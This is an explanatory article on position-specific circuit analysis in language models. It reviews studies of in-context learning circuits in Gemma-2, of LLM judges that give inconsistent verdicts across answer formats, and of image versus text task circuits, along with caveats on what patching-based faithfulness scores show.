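The aim was to recover at least 90% of the full model's accuracy with as few kinds of edge as possible. With ten examples, all five circuits reach 90%. With five, the same circuits recover only about 81% on past tenses and 78% on capitals. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but these two results are 18 and 19 points lower than with ten examples.

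Bakalova and colleagues also applied the same circuits to the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, and recovered at least 90% of the full models' accuracy on prompts with ten examples. However, the parallel circuit alone gets 80% on capitals in the largest model, compared with 89% for the full model, so the links between examples matter much less there. They remain essential for capitalisation, where the parallel circuit gets only 34%.

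### What the edges carry

An edge from "Chisinau" to the last tab could carry the word itself, the fact that it is a city, or the fact that it is the capital of the country before it. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers replaced the keys and values on that type of edge with ones from specially designed prompts. The rest of the circuit stayed in place. For the edges from the outputs to the last tab, the results on capitals were:

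| Examples in the replacement prompt | What they have in common with the original | Does the model still answer correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| other countries with their own capitals | the relation, but not the words | yes |
| countries with the wrong capitals, such as France with London | only the types of word | mostly no |
| random words | only the layout | mostly no |

So these edges carry the relation between the two words, regardless of which words they are. Three other tasks gave the same result, but with athletes and sports, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy even when the examples matched athletes with the wrong sports. Seeing athletes and sports is apparently enough for the model to infer the task. Bakalova and colleagues suggest that this explains why models can sometimes learn from examples with wrong labels.

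The edges between examples carry more general information. On the capitals task, replacing what one input receives from the previous one lowers accuracy only if the replacement isn't a country, so these edges seem to convey that the inputs are countries. Edges between outputs similarly seem to convey the type of output, and in some cases they also carry information about the task. For example, the capitalisation circuit's accuracy with three examples falls from 89% to 56% if the edges between outputs carry values from random words, but only to 81% if those words have capital letters.

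The researchers also replaced only the keys, or only the queries, on the edges to the last tab with those from other valid prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four points. The model therefore doesn't seem to pay more attention to examples that resemble the new input, and the values carry the useful information. PEAP's value edges alone could show this part of the mechanism. The replacement prompts have the same tabs and line breaks, though, so the layout may still determine where the heads attend.

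### Harder prompts need more edges

Verbs such as "put" are the same in the present and the past, so an example that pairs "put" with "put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. With seven such examples out of ten, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but the parallel circuit's accuracy fell from 93% to 56%. The circuit with links between neighbouring examples reached only 68%. Bakalova and colleagues needed a larger set of edges to get to 90%, including several through the separators, which had seemed unnecessary on the easier prompts.

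The model still had 90% accuracy when the values passed from the ambiguous examples to the last tab were replaced with values from a prompt that had only ambiguous examples. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that information about the past-tense task moves from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones and then to the last tab.

Replacing the values passed on from the three clear examples had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to 46% even when the new values came from a prompt with ten clear examples. Those values should contain everything the model needs to recognise the past-tense task, but the model computed them without any ambiguous examples in the prompt. This suggests that the values from clear examples normally include information from the ambiguous ones that helps the model override the signal to copy.

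### From slots to heads

Bakalova and colleagues looked for the heads responsible only after finding the slot-level circuit. They treated each head at each slot as a separate node, estimated its importance from gradients and removed the lowest-scoring 20%. They repeated this until accuracy fell by more than 10% or the loss more than doubled, and kept the last version within those limits. They then used EAP to remove individual edges, again limiting how much performance could drop. Each stage can lower accuracy by up to 10%, so the head-level circuit can be noticeably less faithful than the slot-level circuit.

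The heads that link examples to each other are mostly in the lower half of the model, and those that send information to the last tab are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The model seems to interpret each example using earlier ones, then combine the results. Many of the heads in the second step were already known as function vector heads, whose output can make the model perform the task when inserted into an uninformative prompt. Head 14.0, for instance, sends information from all three outputs to the last tab in every one of the five tasks.

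Head 12.1 takes part in both steps on capitals. It moves information from one output to the next, from the third country to the new one, and from all three outputs to the last tab. A position-pooled circuit could include this head without showing these different roles.

Merging the examples would also hide the first step. An earlier circuit for the same model, by Kharlapenko and colleagues, has one node for all inputs and another for all outputs. In such a graph, an edge from "Moldova" to "Chisinau" looks the same as one from "Moldova" to "Tbilisi", and an edge from "Chisinau" to "Tbilisi" becomes a loop from the output node to itself. Readers then can't tell whether the model processes each example independently or uses earlier examples to interpret later ones.

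### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to grade text, but the same model can give inconsistent verdicts when the answer format changes, for example from a 1-to-5 rating to a yes or no. To find out why, Feldhus and colleagues applied their form of PEAP to five models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged grammar, logical consistency, the similarity of two sentences, how positive a review was and how helpful a response was. Each task had a rating version and a classification version.

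Each pair of prompts asks the same question about two texts that deserve opposite verdicts, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or a five-star and a one-star review. Any difference between the two runs therefore comes from the texts. The output measure is the expected rating:

expected rating = sum over r from 1 to 5 of r × P(r)

Here P(r) is the model's probability for rating r. Feldhus and colleagues reverse the sign of an edge's score when the clean prompt has the worse text, so that scores from the two kinds of pair don't cancel. This also cancels the scores of edges that raise the rating in both cases, which is useful because those edges don't distinguish good text from bad.

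For each task, the researchers compared the rating circuit with the classification circuit. They call the part the two circuits share the Latent Evaluator, and the parts specific to one format the Task Formatter. The Latent Evaluator is mainly in the middle and later layers. They think it computes a judgment, which the Task Formatter then turns into a number or a word, and that the inconsistency arises in this last step.

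Token positions let us trace the route in more detail. When Gemma-3-12B rates grammar, some early heads move information around within the sentence. Several heads in layers 18 to 23 carry it into the question that follows, and heads near the end of the model move it to the word "Rating". When the model compares two sentences, information also gathers at the question mark before moving on. Three heads in the last few layers (45.3, 46.12 and 47.7) are shared by both tasks' circuits and mostly move information from the end of the question to "Rating". Their position suggests that they pass on a judgment already made.

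### Moving a judgment between formats

Feldhus and colleagues tested their account by recording the Latent Evaluator's activations on a prompt that received five stars and inserting them into the model's run on a classification prompt that it would normally answer negatively. If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks, and in 66% of cases on the fifth, reviews.

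The other models mostly didn't follow this pattern. Across all models, at least half of the answers changed in only 8 of the 24 combinations the researchers tested. On logical consistency, fewer than 5% of answers changed in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the Task Formatter, especially when it has to choose between three labels. But they acknowledge that the Latent Evaluator's activations could depend on the format in these cases, which would contradict the idea of a shared judgment.

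Adding a single direction to the activations worked more consistently. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between good and bad sentences in the grammar task, then added twice that difference while the model judged logical consistency. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94. Random changes of the same size lowered ratings in all 20 control runs on Gemma-3-12B. This is good evidence that rating tasks share a signal. The evidence doesn't extend to different formats, because a direction from a yes-or-no prompt failed to raise ratings on the same task.

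Ablation gave a less clear result. Zeroing the Latent Evaluator destroyed the models' ability to judge, and on most knowledge tests it did less harm than zeroing the same number of random components. The researchers conclude that judging is a fairly separate function in all the models except Gemma-3-12B. But in Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the evaluator reduced accuracy on a factual recall test from 45% to 5%, and zeroing random components reduced it to 3%. Because both ablations did so much damage, this comparison can't show that ablating the evaluator left knowledge intact.

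### What recovery with a few edges means

At most 200 edges recover nearly all of the rating signal in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. To measure this faithfulness, Feldhus and colleagues run the model on the corrupted prompt, restore the highest-ranked edges to their clean values at the right token positions, and calculate the fraction of the difference in expected rating that this recovers, where 0 means none and 1 means all. They report the median over prompt pairs. In Gemma-3-12B, it reached 0.96 on logical consistency with 25 edges and 1.00 on sentence similarity with 50. In Gemma-3-27B, it reached 1.02 on response helpfulness with five edges.

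The failures include reviews and helpfulness in Gemma-3-12B, where recovery stayed low even with 200 edges. The method found many of the same edges on different halves of the data, so these circuits were more stable than chance, but they were not enough to produce the ratings. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery on reviews peaked at about 0.40 and then declined as the researchers restored more edges.

The successful cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A restored edge carries a value from a complete clean run, and that value may depend on components that aren't in the circuit. For example, suppose a judgment follows a single route in which an early MLP detects a grammatical error, a late head reads the result, and the head's output determines the rating. The clean rating is 4.5 and the corrupted one is 1.5. The proposed circuit contains only the last edge, from the head to the output.

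| Test | What the last edge carries | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the edge in a corrupted run | the head's output from the clean run | 4.5 | 1 |
| Ablate everything else in a clean run | the head's output, computed from corrupted inputs | 1.5 | 0 |

The first test gives a perfect score to a circuit that leaves out the MLP that detects the error. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring a single neuron brings back the answer, because restoration only has to include a cross-section of the circuit. Corrupting one component at a time, however, reveals all three components that the model needs.

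Feldhus and colleagues take their scale from Mueller and colleagues, but that benchmark uses the stricter kind of test, so the scores aren't comparable.

The five edges in Gemma-3-27B are in deep layers, where the model may already have finished judging the text. The result shows that the judgment passes through those edges, or at least that they can deliver it, but not that five edges are enough to judge a response. Feldhus and colleagues also ablated edges in order of importance and found that judgment eventually collapsed, in some cases after the first edge. This confirms that some of the edges are necessary, but it doesn't test whether the circuit is complete. They could test completeness by running the strict test on the same 200 edges and adding earlier ones until the score recovers.

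### Comparing circuits without their positions

To compare tasks, Feldhus and colleagues ignore the positions of the top-ranked edges and look only at which components they connect. They can then compare a prompt of one short sentence with a prompt of two, or with a long response, even though most positions have no counterpart. The comparison also shows when different tasks reuse the same components.

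Ignoring positions means a component can count as shared between tasks even when it does different things in each. In Gemma-3-12B, when the model rates grammar, head 20.9 moves information from the end of the sentence to later parts of the question. When the model compares two sentences, the same head picks out the words in the second sentence that differ from the first. The overlap between the tasks includes this head but doesn't show that its role differs. All five rating prompts end with "Rating:", so the researchers could have kept positions for those tokens and dropped them only for the text and the question.

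The choice of edges is also less certain than the choice of components. On ten pairs, the top 200 edges from PEAP and ACDC overlapped by only 2% to 3% (Jaccard similarity) in the two models tested, though this was still well above chance. The components overlapped by 16% in Qwen2.5-7B and 31% in Gemma-3-12B. Rewording the question changed the circuits about as much as using different data did, but rewording it and also renaming labels such as "Sentence:" changed them considerably more. A claim about a particular edge therefore needs a separate test, even if the overall route seems clear.

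### The same task with images and with text

Grouping positions can be a useful compromise when they don't match exactly. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three models that accept both images and text. They gave each model matching image and text versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The models were usually more accurate with text.

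The researchers found a circuit for each version, made up of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at specific positions. They split the circuits into three groups of positions: the data (the image or the text), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. The two circuits shared almost no components at the data positions. After correcting for chance, the overlap was 12% at the question and 38% at the last token.

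To check whether these structural differences mattered, Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the image and text circuits, one group of positions at a time. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the components at the question positions or the last token, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped those at the data positions. Different components seem to do equivalent work on the question and the answer, while images and text need different processing at the start. The researchers could not have located this difference by swapping whole circuits.

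Words don't naturally match patches of an image, so the researchers ignored positions within the data group. When they swapped those components, they kept them active at every data position, so the failure can't come from choosing the wrong image patches. But the swap doesn't show which patches matter or how information moves between them, and the circuits have no edges that could show this.

Nikankin and colleagues used this result to improve the models. The representation of an image becomes more similar to that of the matching text in later layers, but by then much of the information has already moved to the question's tokens. They therefore copied the later representations back into earlier layers at the image positions, which raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap between images and text. They report results for the best combination of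 layers for each model and task, so some of the gain may come from choosing among many combinations. The same procedure usually helped less with text, which supports their explanation.

### How to read a position-specific circuit

The first step in describing a position-specific circuit is to name each position by its role, such as "the output of the second example", rather than by an index such as "position 9", because a reader can check the role against any prompt. If a position contains several tokens, the description should list them, because a route through it may depend on information moving between those tokens.

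Each important cross-position edge then needs a specific claim about what it carries, along with at least one alternative. For example, the edge in head 12.1 from "Chisinau" to "Tbilisi" might carry the fact that the outputs are cities, or it might carry the relation between a country and its capital. Attribution scores can't distinguish between these claims, since the edge would matter in either case.

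Patching can test what the model needs from this edge. Replacing "Chisinau" on the edge with a city that isn't Moldova's capital removes the relation but keeps the type of word. If accuracy stays the same, the model doesn't need the relation from this edge. Replacing "Chisinau" with a random word removes both the relation and the type of word, so accuracy should fall if the first claim is right. Everything outside the circuit should remain ablated during the test, or the information may reach the answer by another route.

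If nothing changes in either case, the edge may be unimportant, or another head may carry the same information. Patching both heads together helps distinguish these possibilities. Bakalova and colleagues patched the edges between outputs in all heads at once and found that, on the capitals task, accuracy fell clearly only when the replacements weren't cities. This supports the claim about cities for the heads as a group, but head 12.1 would need its own test. Repeating the test with ambiguous examples would also be useful, because in the past-tense task some edges with little effect on easy prompts became necessary on harder ones.
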